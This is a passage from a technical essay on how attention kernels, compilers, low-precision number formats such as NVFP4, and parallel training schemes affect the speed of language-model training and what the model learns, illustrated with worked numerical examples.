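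How much tolerance is a harder question for newer kernels. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, sped up version 4 by a further 7.3% on average over 24 test cases. Their kernel combines changes that are the same in different senses:

- It skips blocks of scores that the model is going to ignore anyway. The outputs stay identical bit for bit.
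- In some cases it subtracts a fixed number from every score instead of the running maximum. Any fixed number cancels out when softmax divides by the total, so this is mathematically equivalent as long as nothing overflows.
- In the same cases it builds exponentials directly in BF16 with a rougher approximation, which is off by up to 6.9%, against 0.39% for correct rounding. All of the results are too high by at least 4.4%, so dividing by the total cancels most of the error, but not all of it.

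Stashuk and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel is measurably less precise. Precision falls most in the query gradients, where the worst relative error rises from 0.24% to 1.47%. They tested the kernel on random numbers, not in a training run, so its effect on the loss is unknown. The rough exponentials affect only attention in which every token can attend to every other. Language models normally use causal attention, in which a token attends only to earlier ones, and the speedup for causal attention was just 3.1%. The worst error in its query gradients still rose to 1.27%, because for most text lengths the kernel adds up these gradients in a compact integer format.

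Even a kernel with exact formulas can cause problems when it uses low-precision numbers. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) uses FlashAttention as its case study. Stashuk and colleagues had to add a correction for the first 128 tokens of a text because rounding the saved output distorted the gradients for those tokens.

These optimizations don't last long. *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents 4-bit and 8-bit attention kernels for training, also notes that the B300, a later Blackwell chip, calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200. Stashuk and colleagues therefore expect less benefit from replacing the exponential unit on the B300. Chips of the same generation can also differ. According to *MpFA* (2026), kernels for the consumer version of Blackwell can't make full use of the data-center version, which has an extra kind of on-chip memory. If kernel engineers stopped work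 while chip makers kept releasing new chips, utilization would probably fall with each generation.

### What a compiler does

Dao and colleagues wrote FlashAttention by hand in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs, and hoped that a compiler would one day generate such kernels from ordinary model code. Compilers already do part of this job. *Three Framework Problems*, a chapter of a Harvard textbook, explains that the software researchers use to write models includes compilers that fuse steps, reuse memory and assign work to devices.

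Fusion, the simplest of these optimizations, combines several kernels into one. Suppose a model adds a constant to every number in an array, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies the results by a scale factor. Three separate kernels would each read the whole array from main memory and write it back, making six passes over the data. A compiler can replace them with one kernel that reads each number once, does all three steps, and writes the result, making two passes. Compilers also choose how to lay out an array in memory, for instance by rows or by columns, so that the next kernel can read neighboring numbers together.

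A compiler can also rewrite the calculation itself. For example, multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by two large square matrices takes about 2 billion operations if the program multiplies the matrices together first, but only about 4 million if it multiplies the list by one matrix and then the result by the other. The answers are mathematically equivalent. Good sequences of rewrites are hard to find, because a step that slows the program down may make a much faster version possible later. Earlier compilers usually accepted only rewrites that made the program faster immediately. *Optimizing DNN Computation with Relaxed Graph Substitutions* proposed a search that also tries rewrites that temporarily slow the program down.

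In the Imperial College London lecture *Computation Graph and Operator-level Optimization*, Zhao calls such compiler optimizations "lossless" and algorithmic ones mainly "lossy". "Lossless" here has to mean mathematically equivalent rather than bit-for-bit identical, since fusing or reordering steps can change the rounding.

Triton is a widely used language for writing kernels, with its own compiler. The programmer describes what to do with one block of data, and the compiler works out how to spread the work over threads and move the data through memory. Engineers can also list several block sizes, and the software times each one and keeps the fastest. Many researchers use Triton indirectly through torch.compile, a function in the PyTorch framework that records the steps of a model, fuses those it can and generates Triton kernels for them. *CAKE* (2026) pairs a compiler with AI agents that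 write kernels.

Compilers haven't made kernel engineers unnecessary. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 ran up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version of attention. Six months later Stashuk and colleagues overtook it with an extended form of Triton, but they specified the use of on-chip memory and the timing of tasks themselves rather than leaving these to the compiler. Better compilers do make it quicker and easier to try new kinds of attention. FlashAttention-4 is written in a language embedded in Python, and its forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for FlashAttention-3.

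### MLPerf's working test of equivalence

Chip and server makers compete over training speed, so they need a practical rule for when two training runs count as the same. They use the one from MLPerf Training, a set of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Each test measures how long entrants take to train a given model on a given dataset to a target quality. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants in the closed division may rewrite the reference program but must use the same model, while entrants in the open division may use a different one.

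The closed division fixes the model, and also the data preparation, the training method, the optimizer and the quality target, according to Dell Technologies' overview of an earlier round. In *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission*, Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2025) explain that entrants in a recent test with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B can adjust only the batch size, the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the warmup (the period at the start when the steps grow to full size).

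MLPerf entrants can choose the chips, the kernels, the compiler and, within limits, the number format. Cisco's entries in the June 2026 round used 8-bit numbers on NVIDIA chips and a mix of 16-bit and 4-bit numbers on AMD chips, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026). These formats change the rounding far more than reordering a sum does, so MLPerf can't rely on the model's definition alone and also tests how training progresses.

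To hold the learning method constant, MLPerf's closed division compares each entry's rate of learning with the reference program's. Dell Technologies describes a compliance checker that tests whether an entry's convergence deviates from the reference. If an entry reaches the target in fewer passes over the data than the reference would with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts its time to what the expected number of passes would have taken. Suppose the reference needs 10 passes and an entry needs 8, which take 40 minutes. The entry's official time would be about 50 minutes. The adjustment removes any gain from needing fewer passes and leaves only the gain from running each pass faster. The closed division therefore comes close to measuring hardware and systems work directly.

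The test is loose, though. Training times vary from run to run, so MLCommons discards the fastest and slowest results and averages the rest, but the averages for language models still vary by about 5%. An earlier round required only three runs for a large language model. A kernel that made learning 2% slower could easily pass. The targets are also easy compared with a real training run. The test with Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's largest models, stops at a loss of 5.6, while the small GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 18.2, which corresponds to a loss of 2.9. The two figures come from different text and tokens, but a model with 405 billion parameters gets below 5.6 early in its training, so the test would miss rounding problems that appear later. MLPerf also doesn't compare the behavior of the finished models.

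### Kernels that make new models practical

A comparison with a reference program also assumes that somebody could already train the model. Some kernels matter most because they let people train models that they couldn't train before. FlashAttention did this for long texts, and Dao and colleagues' results for the small GPT-2 make it possible to separate the effect of the kernel from the effect of the longer text:

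| Software | Text length (tokens) | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 1,024 | 4.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 1,024 | 2.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 4,096 | 3.6 days | 17.5 |

Changing only the kernel saved two days and left the perplexity unchanged. Lengthening the text improved the perplexity, and the run was still faster than the one with the old kernel. Whether this improvement is a gain in operation efficiency depends on how operations are counted. Assuming the same number of training tokens, the nominal operation count is the same in all three rows, so the last run seems to reach a lower perplexity with the same number of operations. But that count leaves out attention, which in a model 768 numbers wide, like this one, adds about 17% to the other arithmetic at 1,024 tokens and 67% at 4,096. The run with longer texts therefore needed roughly 43%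 more operations in total.

FlashAttention is mathematically equivalent to standard attention, but it let a Transformer handle inputs so long that standard attention was unusable. In a test called Path-X, a model receives an image one pixel at a time, as a sequence of about 16,000, and has to decide whether a path connects two points. Every earlier Transformer had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing. With FlashAttention, a Transformer got 61.4% right. Longer inputs didn't always improve accuracy. On European court cases, it rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384.

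Mamba, a language model design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, depended even more on its kernel. Instead of comparing all pairs of tokens, Mamba carries a summary h of the text so far and updates it at each token:

h′ = a × h + b

Earlier models of this type used the same a for every token, which allowed a fast shortcut for training. In Mamba the update depends on the token, so what the model retains can vary with the text, but the shortcut no longer works. Processing the tokens one by one would leave most of a GPU idle. Mamba's kernel instead uses a parallel scan, which relies on the fact that two successive updates, (a₁, b₁) and then (a₂, b₂), are equivalent to the single update (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂). The kernel combines neighboring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Like FlashAttention,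 it keeps the large intermediate results on the chip and recalculates them for the backward pass. Without this kernel, the design would have been too slow to compete with Transformers.

The third case is MegaBlocks, a set of kernels from 2022 for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token to one or a few of many small networks called experts. Earlier software handled all the experts in one batch, so each had to receive the same number of tokens. For example, a router might send 1,000 tokens to four experts in groups of 400, 300, 200 and 100. If each expert has room for 250, then 200 tokens are left out while 200 places stay empty. Giving every expert room for 400 would fit all the tokens, but the chip would process 1,600 places for 1,000 tokens. MegaBlocks' kernels handle groups of unequal size, so every token is processed by its expert and very little arithmetic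 is wasted.

Whether MegaBlocks changes learning depends on what it is compared with. It is mathematically equivalent to the version with room for 400 tokens, apart from the wasted work. It isn't equivalent to the version with room for 250, which many people used because it needed less computation, even though it left some tokens unprocessed. MLCommons (2026) now forbids entrants to restrict the experts' capacity to save memory in its MLPerf benchmark based on the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3.

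A faster kernel doesn't change what a given model learns, apart from rounding differences, but it can change which models researchers train. Once a kernel makes longer texts or a new architecture practical, researchers switch to models that may learn more from each operation. An analyst who measures operation efficiency would then credit Mamba's gains to its architecture and none of them to the scan kernel, even though the architecture was of little use without that kernel.

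## Whether lower numerical precision changes what a network learns

A shorter number format has far more opportunity than a better kernel to change what a model learns, because it changes the numbers in nearly every large multiplication of the training run, while a better kernel mostly changes the order of the arithmetic. Engineers use short formats anyway because chips are much faster with them. On NVIDIA's GB200, a Blackwell system, peak arithmetic is four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, according to the company's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

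### How the formats round

A floating-point number has one sign bit, some exponent bits that pick a power of two, and some fraction bits that place the number between that power and the next:

value = ± 2^exponent × (1 + fraction)

The number 3.3, for example, is 2 × 1.65. A format with a single fraction bit can store only 2 × 1 and 2 × 1.5 between 2 and 4, so it rounds 3.3 to 3.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | 3.3 becomes | Error | Largest number |
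|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.29999995 | 0.0000014% | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 3.30078 | 0.024% | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.29688 | 0.095% | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 3.25 | 1.5% | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 3.5 | 6.1% | 57,344 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 9.1% | 6 |

A floating-point format's exponent bits set its range and its fraction bits set its precision. FP16 is more precise than BF16, but very small gradients become zero in FP16 unless engineers scale them up first. BF16 has nearly the same range as FP32, which is why it became the usual format for training language models. FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

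Training recipes use the lowest-precision formats mainly for the inputs to large matrix multiplications. The chip adds up the products in FP32, and the optimizer keeps an FP32 copy of the parameters. Without that copy, many small updates would be lost to rounding, just as adding 1 to 256 has no effect in BF16.

### What it takes to train in 4 bits

Eight magnitudes can't cover the range of values in a network, so 4-bit formats store a shared scale with each small block of numbers. The chip divides each block by its scale before rounding and multiplies by the scale afterward. MXFP4, an open standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers with a power-of-two scale. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with an E4M3 scale, plus one FP32 scale for the whole matrix.

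If the largest number in a block is 3.3, mapping it to 6, the top of the FP4 range, requires a scale of 0.55. The nearest scales available in MXFP4 are 0.5 and 1, and engineers usually round up so that nothing exceeds the range. NVFP4 can use 0.5625 (ignoring the scale for the whole matrix).

| Original number | MXFP4, scale 1 | NVFP4, scale 0.5625 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3 | 3.375 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 2.25 |
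| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.281 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.281 |

Better scales weren't enough for NVIDIA's engineers. When they quantized every large matrix to NVFP4 and changed nothing else, training diverged early. They added four techniques:

- **Some layers in BF16.** The last layers need more range and precision than FP4 has. In a test with 1.2 billion parameters, training converged when the last four blocks of layers stayed in BF16. Attention's own multiplications, softmax and the embeddings stay in 16 or 32 bits too.
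- **Stochastic rounding of gradients.** Ordinary rounding turns 3.3 into 3 every time. Stochastic rounding gives 3 with a probability of 70% and 4 with a probability of 30%, so the average is still 3.3 and the errors tend to cancel over many steps. It adds noise, though, and the small model diverged when the engineers applied it to parameters or to the layers' inputs.
- **Mixing out large values.** One very large number forces a large scale on its block, and its neighbors round to zero. A Hadamard transform replaces numbers with sums and differences. For example, it turns the pair (10, 0) into (7.07, 7.07). The engineers transform both matrices in a multiplication in such a way that the two transforms cancel in the product.
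- **Square blocks for parameters.** The backward pass uses each parameter matrix transposed. If blocks run along rows, the transposed matrix has different blocks and rounds differently, so the gradient belongs to a slightly different network. Blocks of 16 × 16 round the same way in both directions.

In a larger model with 12 billion parameters, removing any one of these techniques made the loss worse.

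### How much 4-bit training changes the result

NVIDIA trained the 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, with 16% of the layers that multiply by parameter matrices kept in BF16, and compared it with an FP8 run on the same data. The loss was less than 1% higher in NVFP4 for most of the run. The gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, when the training program shrinks the step size. Scores on groups of tasks went both ways:

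| Tasks | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the drop in coding performance. That is plausible, since there was only one run per format, but the runs can't rule out a real effect.

Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of the run, from 8.2 trillion tokens onward, closed the loss gap. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and put about 6% of all the arithmetic in higher precision. Switching only the backward pass didn't help.

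In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared training recipes, using BF16 as the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active per token, on up to 1 trillion tokens. Their best recipe finished with a loss less than 1.2% above BF16 in the first model and less than 0.81% above it in the second. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. They also repeated runs, which NVIDIA's comparison did not do. Three repeats of the same run differed by at most about 0.06%, too little to explain either the improvement or the remaining gap to BF16.

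The effect on task scores was much harder to detect. Of 12 scores or group averages, only two differed between the recipes by more than the spread of the repeated runs, and both favored the recipe with the lower loss. On code, repeated runs of a single recipe differed by about 6%, more than the 4.8% drop in NVIDIA's larger model.

Agrusa and colleagues also found that problems can appear late in training. With every layer quantized, even their best recipe diverged on the 8-billion-parameter model, but only after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Engineers can check a mathematically equivalent kernel in a few training steps, but they may need a long training run to check a 4-bit recipe.

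By 2025 developers commonly used BF16 for attention and FP8 for the other large multiplications, according to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*. Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their number formats, but NVIDIA has published detailed reports on two open-weight models that it trained in NVFP4. NVIDIA sells the chips that make 4-bit arithmetic fast, so it has an interest in good results, but its reports also describe failures.

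*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA trained it in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, but kept the last 15% of the network, the attention projections and the embeddings in BF16. The number of gradients that were exactly zero grew during training, eventually reaching 7% of the parameters. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens, and the BF16 version needed at least 10 trillion tokens to reach the same number. The affected parameters also had tiny gradients in BF16, and 4-bit rounding turned these into zeros. Switching to 8 bits near the end of the run improved the loss but not the scores on tasks, so the engineers stayed with NVFP4.

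*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. A second complete run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so the engineers copied the model at three points, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared its loss with that of the 4-bit NVFP4 run. The NVFP4 loss was 0.33% and 0.34% higher at the end of the first two tests and 0.03% higher at the end of the third. A complete BF16 run might have gained more, because these copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits. The 0.03% is also hard to interpret, because both versions were becoming unstable at the time.

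Training became unstable twice. The first instability, at about 8 trillion tokens, occurred because the engineers had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16, a 16-bit format, instead of FP32 to reduce communication. Some of these gradients came from a secondary task, predicting tokens further ahead, and were so small that BF16 lost them in the sum. Going back to FP32 solved the problem. The second instability, at about 16 trillion tokens, continued after the engineers switched from 4-bit training to BF16. 4-bit rounding was therefore probably not the immediate cause, although the switch couldn't undo any effects of the earlier 4-bit training. The engineers never found the cause, and they shortened the run.

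### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Researchers also try to predict the loss penalty from the number of bits. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted the first widely used formula to 465 small training runs. They treat a model trained with fewer bits as if it had fewer parameters. Their formula for the loss has the same form as the one that Ho and colleagues started from, but the effective number of parameters depends on the number of bits. If a model has N parameters and trains with P bits per number, then

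Nₑ = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

Nₑ is the effective number of parameters, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube appears because rounding reduces Nₑ separately for the parameters, the inputs to each layer and the attention calculation. Kumar and colleagues assume that the compute needed for an operation is proportional to P, so a run on D tokens takes the equivalent of 6NDP/16 operations at 16-bit precision.

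To reach a given Nₑ with a given amount of data, the cost is therefore proportional to P ÷ (1 − e^(−P/γ))³. Nothing in this expression depends on the size of the run, so the best number of bits is the same for small and large budgets. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8. They also warn that going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large. A γ of 4 roughly reproduces both results:

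| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Parameters needed for the 16-bit loss | Cost relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1× | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.46× | 0.73 |
| 4 | 25% | 3.75× | 0.94 |
| 2 | 6% | 15.5× | 1.94 |

By this formula, moving from 16 to 8 bits reduces the cost by 27% but requires 46% more operations, so the cost gain is 1.37 and the operation gain is 0.68.

The exact numbers are out of date. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula mostly to models of 30 to 220 million parameters with simple integer rounding, and they didn't test the models on tasks. The formula also has an exception when a developer has already fixed the model's size, because the best precision then rises slowly with the amount of data.

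Later methods have changed the multiplier. *QuEST* (2025) fits a separate effective share for each number of bits and finds that, with its training method, 4 bits gives a better trade-off than any higher precision. Agrusa and colleagues explain that Quartet, another 2025 method, treats rounding errors in the forward pass as a loss of parameters and biased rounding in the backward pass as a loss of data. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses an effective number of parameters. But the best precision fell from 7 or 8 bits to about 4 within months because researchers found better ways to train with few bits, so the penalty depends on the training method as well as the number format. Theory is less developed. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) calls the understanding of low-precision scaling "predominantly empirical" and derives results only for a much simpler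 kind of model.

### When cheaper operations outweigh a higher loss

A developer can make up for a higher loss by training for longer, so a lower-precision format saves money only if its speedup outweighs the extra training. NVIDIA compared the two 4-bit formats in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The loss was about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. As a rough estimate, if closing each percentage point of the gap multiplies the tokens needed by 1.36, NVFP4 would need about 59% more tokens to match BF16, since 1.36^1.5 ≈ 1.59.

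The 20-billion-parameter run in the earlier cost example used 3 trillion tokens and cost $500,000 in BF16. Suppose its chips support 4-bit arithmetic, and 60% of the time goes to multiplications that would run four times as fast in NVFP4. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, each token would take 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 4 = 55% of the original time.

| Plan | Tokens | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
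| BF16 throughout | 3 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | $500,000 |
| NVFP4, accepting a 1.5% higher loss | 3 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | $275,000 |
| NVFP4, training longer to match the loss | 4.8 trillion | 5.7 × 10²³ | $436,000 |
| NVFP4, then BF16 for the last 18% | 3 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | about $315,000 |

Training longer still saves 13%, but only because so much of the work speeds up. If multiplications that could use NVFP4 took less than about half of the time, matching the BF16 loss would take longer than training in BF16. The late switch takes much less time, provided that it closes the loss gap to BF16 as it closed the gap to FP8 in NVIDIA's run. A developer who cares about task scores may choose the second plan and ignore the difference in loss.

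### When rounding changes the outcome

Rounding can ruin a training run or make the model learn the wrong thing, and average gaps in loss don't reveal these cases. This can happen even with 16-bit numbers. For more than two years, people who trained GPT-2 in BF16 with FlashAttention reported that the loss could suddenly explode after several thousand steps. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao reproduced one of these failures with the same data in the same order, then changed one part of the calculation at a time.

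The run also failed when attention wasn't split into blocks, so the splitting wasn't the cause. The failure came from one quantity, δ, in a single layer. The backward pass calculates δ for each token by multiplying attention's output by the gradient of that output and adding up the products. The kernel had rounded the output to BF16, which made δ slightly too large on average. The resulting errors also pushed the parameters in nearly the same direction at every step, so they accumulated instead of canceling. Calculating the output in FP32 fixed the run, as did using a mathematically equivalent formula for δ that replaces the output with the attention weights.

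Shared scales can also leak information about later tokens into causal attention. Suppose two neighboring tokens share a power-of-two scale in a 4-bit format, and the earlier token's value is 1.4. If the later token's value is 6, the scale is 1 and 1.4 rounds to 1.5. If the later value is 12, the scale is 2, so 1.4 becomes 0.7, rounds to 0.5, and is scaled back to 1. The earlier token's rounded value therefore depends on the later token, which the model is supposed to predict.

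Velikonivtsev and colleagues measured the effect of this leak in *FLAMIA* by training small models on Wikipedia text and calculating their loss on other text. With their own kernel, models with the leak reached a loss of 0.811 to 0.827, apparently better than the 0.852 of a BF16 model. With exact attention, which has no leak, the same models' loss rose to between 0.888 and 0.940. A model trained in low precision without the leak had a loss of 0.862. Anyone who compared only the losses measured during training would have ranked the damaged models first. The leak is usually harmless in 8-bit formats, because each number has enough exponent bits to absorb a change of scale. FLAMIA's kernels reduce it further or, with slower options, remove it.

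The same experiments show that a check of one training step is weak evidence that training will be stable. In one test, the forward and backward passes handled the boundary between earlier and later tokens slightly differently. The gradients for the queries still pointed in almost the right direction (a cosine similarity of 0.945, where 1 is a perfect match), but the size of the gradient rose from 0.5 to 200,000 during training. With consistent kernels, FLAMIA trained models of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and reached losses of 2.392 with BF16 attention, 2.397 with 8-bit attention and 2.406 with a mix of 4 and 8 bits.

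Putting all of attention into 4 bits remains difficult. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, Hu (2026) got up to 2.13 times the BF16 speed when running a model that way. In training, every run that used MXFP4 for the attention weights and values diverged, so Hu kept those in 8 bits.

Reinforcement learning is sensitive to rounding for another reason. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes good answers more likely. Developers often use one program to write the answers quickly and another to calculate the gradients. The method assumes that both programs assign the same probabilities to the same tokens, but their kernels round differently. If the log-probabilities differed by 0.0005 per token, always in the same direction, the probabilities of a 4,000-token answer would differ by a factor of e², or about 7. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch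 via FP16* (2025) traces the mismatch to BF16's low precision and proposes going back to FP16, whose three extra fraction bits make it eight times as precise. BF16's wider range is an advantage in pretraining, but the paper argues that it is unnecessary for reinforcement learning.

### Systems work and learning method at once

The four senses in which two training runs can be the same come apart as the numbers get shorter:

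| Sense | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | No | No | No |
| Mathematically equivalent | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially |
| Equal loss | Usually, with occasional failures | Nearly | No, typically about 0.3 to 1.5% higher |
| Equal behavior | Seldom tested | Similar task scores in small tests | Similar task scores, little else tested |

Mathematical equivalence is not a useful test here because, without rounding, a run in any format would give the same result as one in FP32. A definition of algorithmic progress that excluded every mathematically equivalent change would therefore exclude even 1-bit training. Comparing losses does work as a test, and current 4-bit recipes fall short of equal loss by many times the variation between repeated runs. The 8-bit column is less certain than it looks, because NVIDIA used FP8 as the reference in its long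 run and didn't measure how much FP8 itself had raised the loss.

A low-precision recipe is both systems work and a learning method. The number format and low-precision kernels make each operation faster. Stochastic rounding, the choice of layers to keep in BF16, and switching precision late in training change the parameter updates. Engineers judge these choices by the loss, as they would a new optimizer.

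How much of this counts as progress in operation efficiency depends on which format is the baseline. Even the best 4-bit recipe needs somewhat more operations than BF16 to reach the same loss. But training in NVFP4 reached the same loss as training in MXFP4 with 1 trillion tokens instead of 1.36 trillion, at the same number of bits per element. That is a 1.36-fold gain in operation efficiency, within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured for most individual improvements to the Transformer. By the same rough conversion, the recipe that Agrusa and colleagues propose saves another 7 to 10% of the tokens.

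Research on these recipes also needs more computing power than most kernel research. By the rule of 6, the full-length runs in the comparison by Agrusa and colleagues took about 2 × 10²² and 5 × 10²² operations. Supervision under MIRI's draft treaty starts at 10²² operations, so a regulator would have been monitoring these experiments as training runs, whether or not the treaty's research rules covered number formats.

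## Parallel training, from splitting one calculation to changing it

Faster kernels barely affect what a model learns, and 4-bit formats affect it a little. The effect of parallelism depends on how the training run is divided among chips. Some divisions give the same updates as a single chip would, apart from rounding, while others use a different training method.

### Schemes that split one calculation

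In data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its texts. Suppose four texts give gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8 for some parameter. A single chip would average them to 5. Two chips with two texts each would get averages of 3 and 7, which also average to 5. Splitting the batch across chips therefore doesn't change the update, as long as the total batch size stays the same.

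Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across chips. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix B. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a scheme in which each of two chips gets half of A's columns. Each column produces its own entries in the result, so the chips can apply the function separately. Splitting A by rows would instead give each chip only part of the sum for each entry. For example, if the parts are 3 and −5 and the function sets negative numbers to zero, the correct result is 0, but applying the function to each part gives 3 + 0 = 3. The chips split B by rows and add their outputs at the end.

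In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few successive layers, called a stage. Later stages have to wait for earlier ones, so *GPipe* (2018) divides the batch into micro-batches that move through the stages one after another. It changes the parameters only after the whole batch has finished, which keeps the update the same. With N stages and m micro-batches, the chips are busy for this share of the time, according to *Breaking the Bubble* (2026):

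m ÷ (m + N − 1)

Nine stages are busy a third of the time with 4 micro-batches and 80% of the time with 32.

ZeRO, a method from Microsoft, removes duplicate data from data parallelism. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count 16 bytes per parameter in ordinary 16-bit training: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer, which keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages. Ordinary data parallelism stores all 16 bytes on every chip. ZeRO makes each chip responsible for updating one slice of the parameters, so the chip needs optimizer data only for that slice. It can also divide the gradients and the parameters themselves, sending parameters to the other chips when they need them. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips:

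| What the chips divide | Bytes per parameter on each chip | Memory per chip | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 1× |
| Optimizer data | 4 + 12/64 | 31.4 GB | 1× |
| Optimizer data and gradients | 2 + 14/64 | 16.6 GB | 1× |
| Everything | 16/64 | 1.9 GB | 1.5× |

ZeRO leaves the optimizer's calculation unchanged but, like FlashAttention, it made larger models practical. Plain data parallelism ran out of memory above about 1.4 billion parameters on the 32 GB chips of the time. ZeRO was used to train a 17-billion-parameter model, then the largest language model.

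### Larger batches

Adding chips at a fixed batch size leaves each chip with less work between exchanges of data, so engineers usually increase the batch too. This changes the training method, because the model takes fewer steps, each based on more text. While the batch is small, doubling it roughly halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, so the run uses almost the same number of tokens. *Power Lines* (2025) calls this "perfect scaling". Once the batch is large enough to give an accurate gradient, adding more text to each step helps little.

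A common model of this trade-off, which goes back to work at OpenAI in 2018, is

tokens = D × (1 + B/B꜀)

steps = S × (1 + B꜀/B)

Here B is the batch size, D is the fewest tokens that could reach the target loss, S is the fewest steps that could reach it, and B꜀ = D/S is the critical batch size. At the critical size, a run needs 2D tokens and 2S steps. At four times that size, it needs 5D tokens and 1.25S steps. The larger batch takes 37.5% fewer steps but 2.5 times as many operations, which is an operation gain of 0.4. A developer with plenty of chips might accept the extra operations to finish sooner.

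The formula is only approximate. It implies that the smallest batch always needs the fewest tokens, but *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the formula doesn't fit runs with a newer learning-rate schedule. The paper derives a replacement in which an intermediate batch size needs the fewest tokens.

Below the critical batch size, large batches work well if engineers retune the learning rate. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compared batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best losses differed by at most 0.004, but the best learning rate grew roughly as the batch size to the power of 0.56, so the largest batch, eight times the size of the smallest, needed a rate about 3.2 times as high.

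The critical size also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. The researchers started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew, which let them train a 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. Their schedule lets more chips work at once, but it also changes the learning method.

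### Balancing the experts

Mixture-of-experts models also link parallelism to learning. Engineers often put the experts on different chips, so if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the other chips sit idle. A common remedy is to add a penalty to the loss. For each expert, the program multiplies its share of the tokens by the average probability the router assigns to it, then adds up these products. With four experts, the sum is 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.25 if they are used equally and 1 if one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability.

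*OLMoE* (2024) reports that this penalty improved the loss, but warns that making the model use all its experts about equally may keep them from specializing. The restriction is tighter when each chip balances only its own tokens, because a chip may process just one or two texts at a time. If those texts are all computer code, the penalty pushes code tokens toward every expert. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found that when chips shared their token counts to balance over the whole batch, the models were better and their experts specialized more clearly by subject.

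### Stale gradients

An asynchronous pipeline avoids idle time by starting the next batch before the previous update has finished, but it then applies gradients calculated with older parameters, which can prevent training from settling. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, its best value is 0, its gradient equals its current value, and each step subtracts the whole gradient. Starting from 4, ordinary training reaches 0 in one step and stays there. With gradients one step late, the parameter goes 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4 and keeps cycling.

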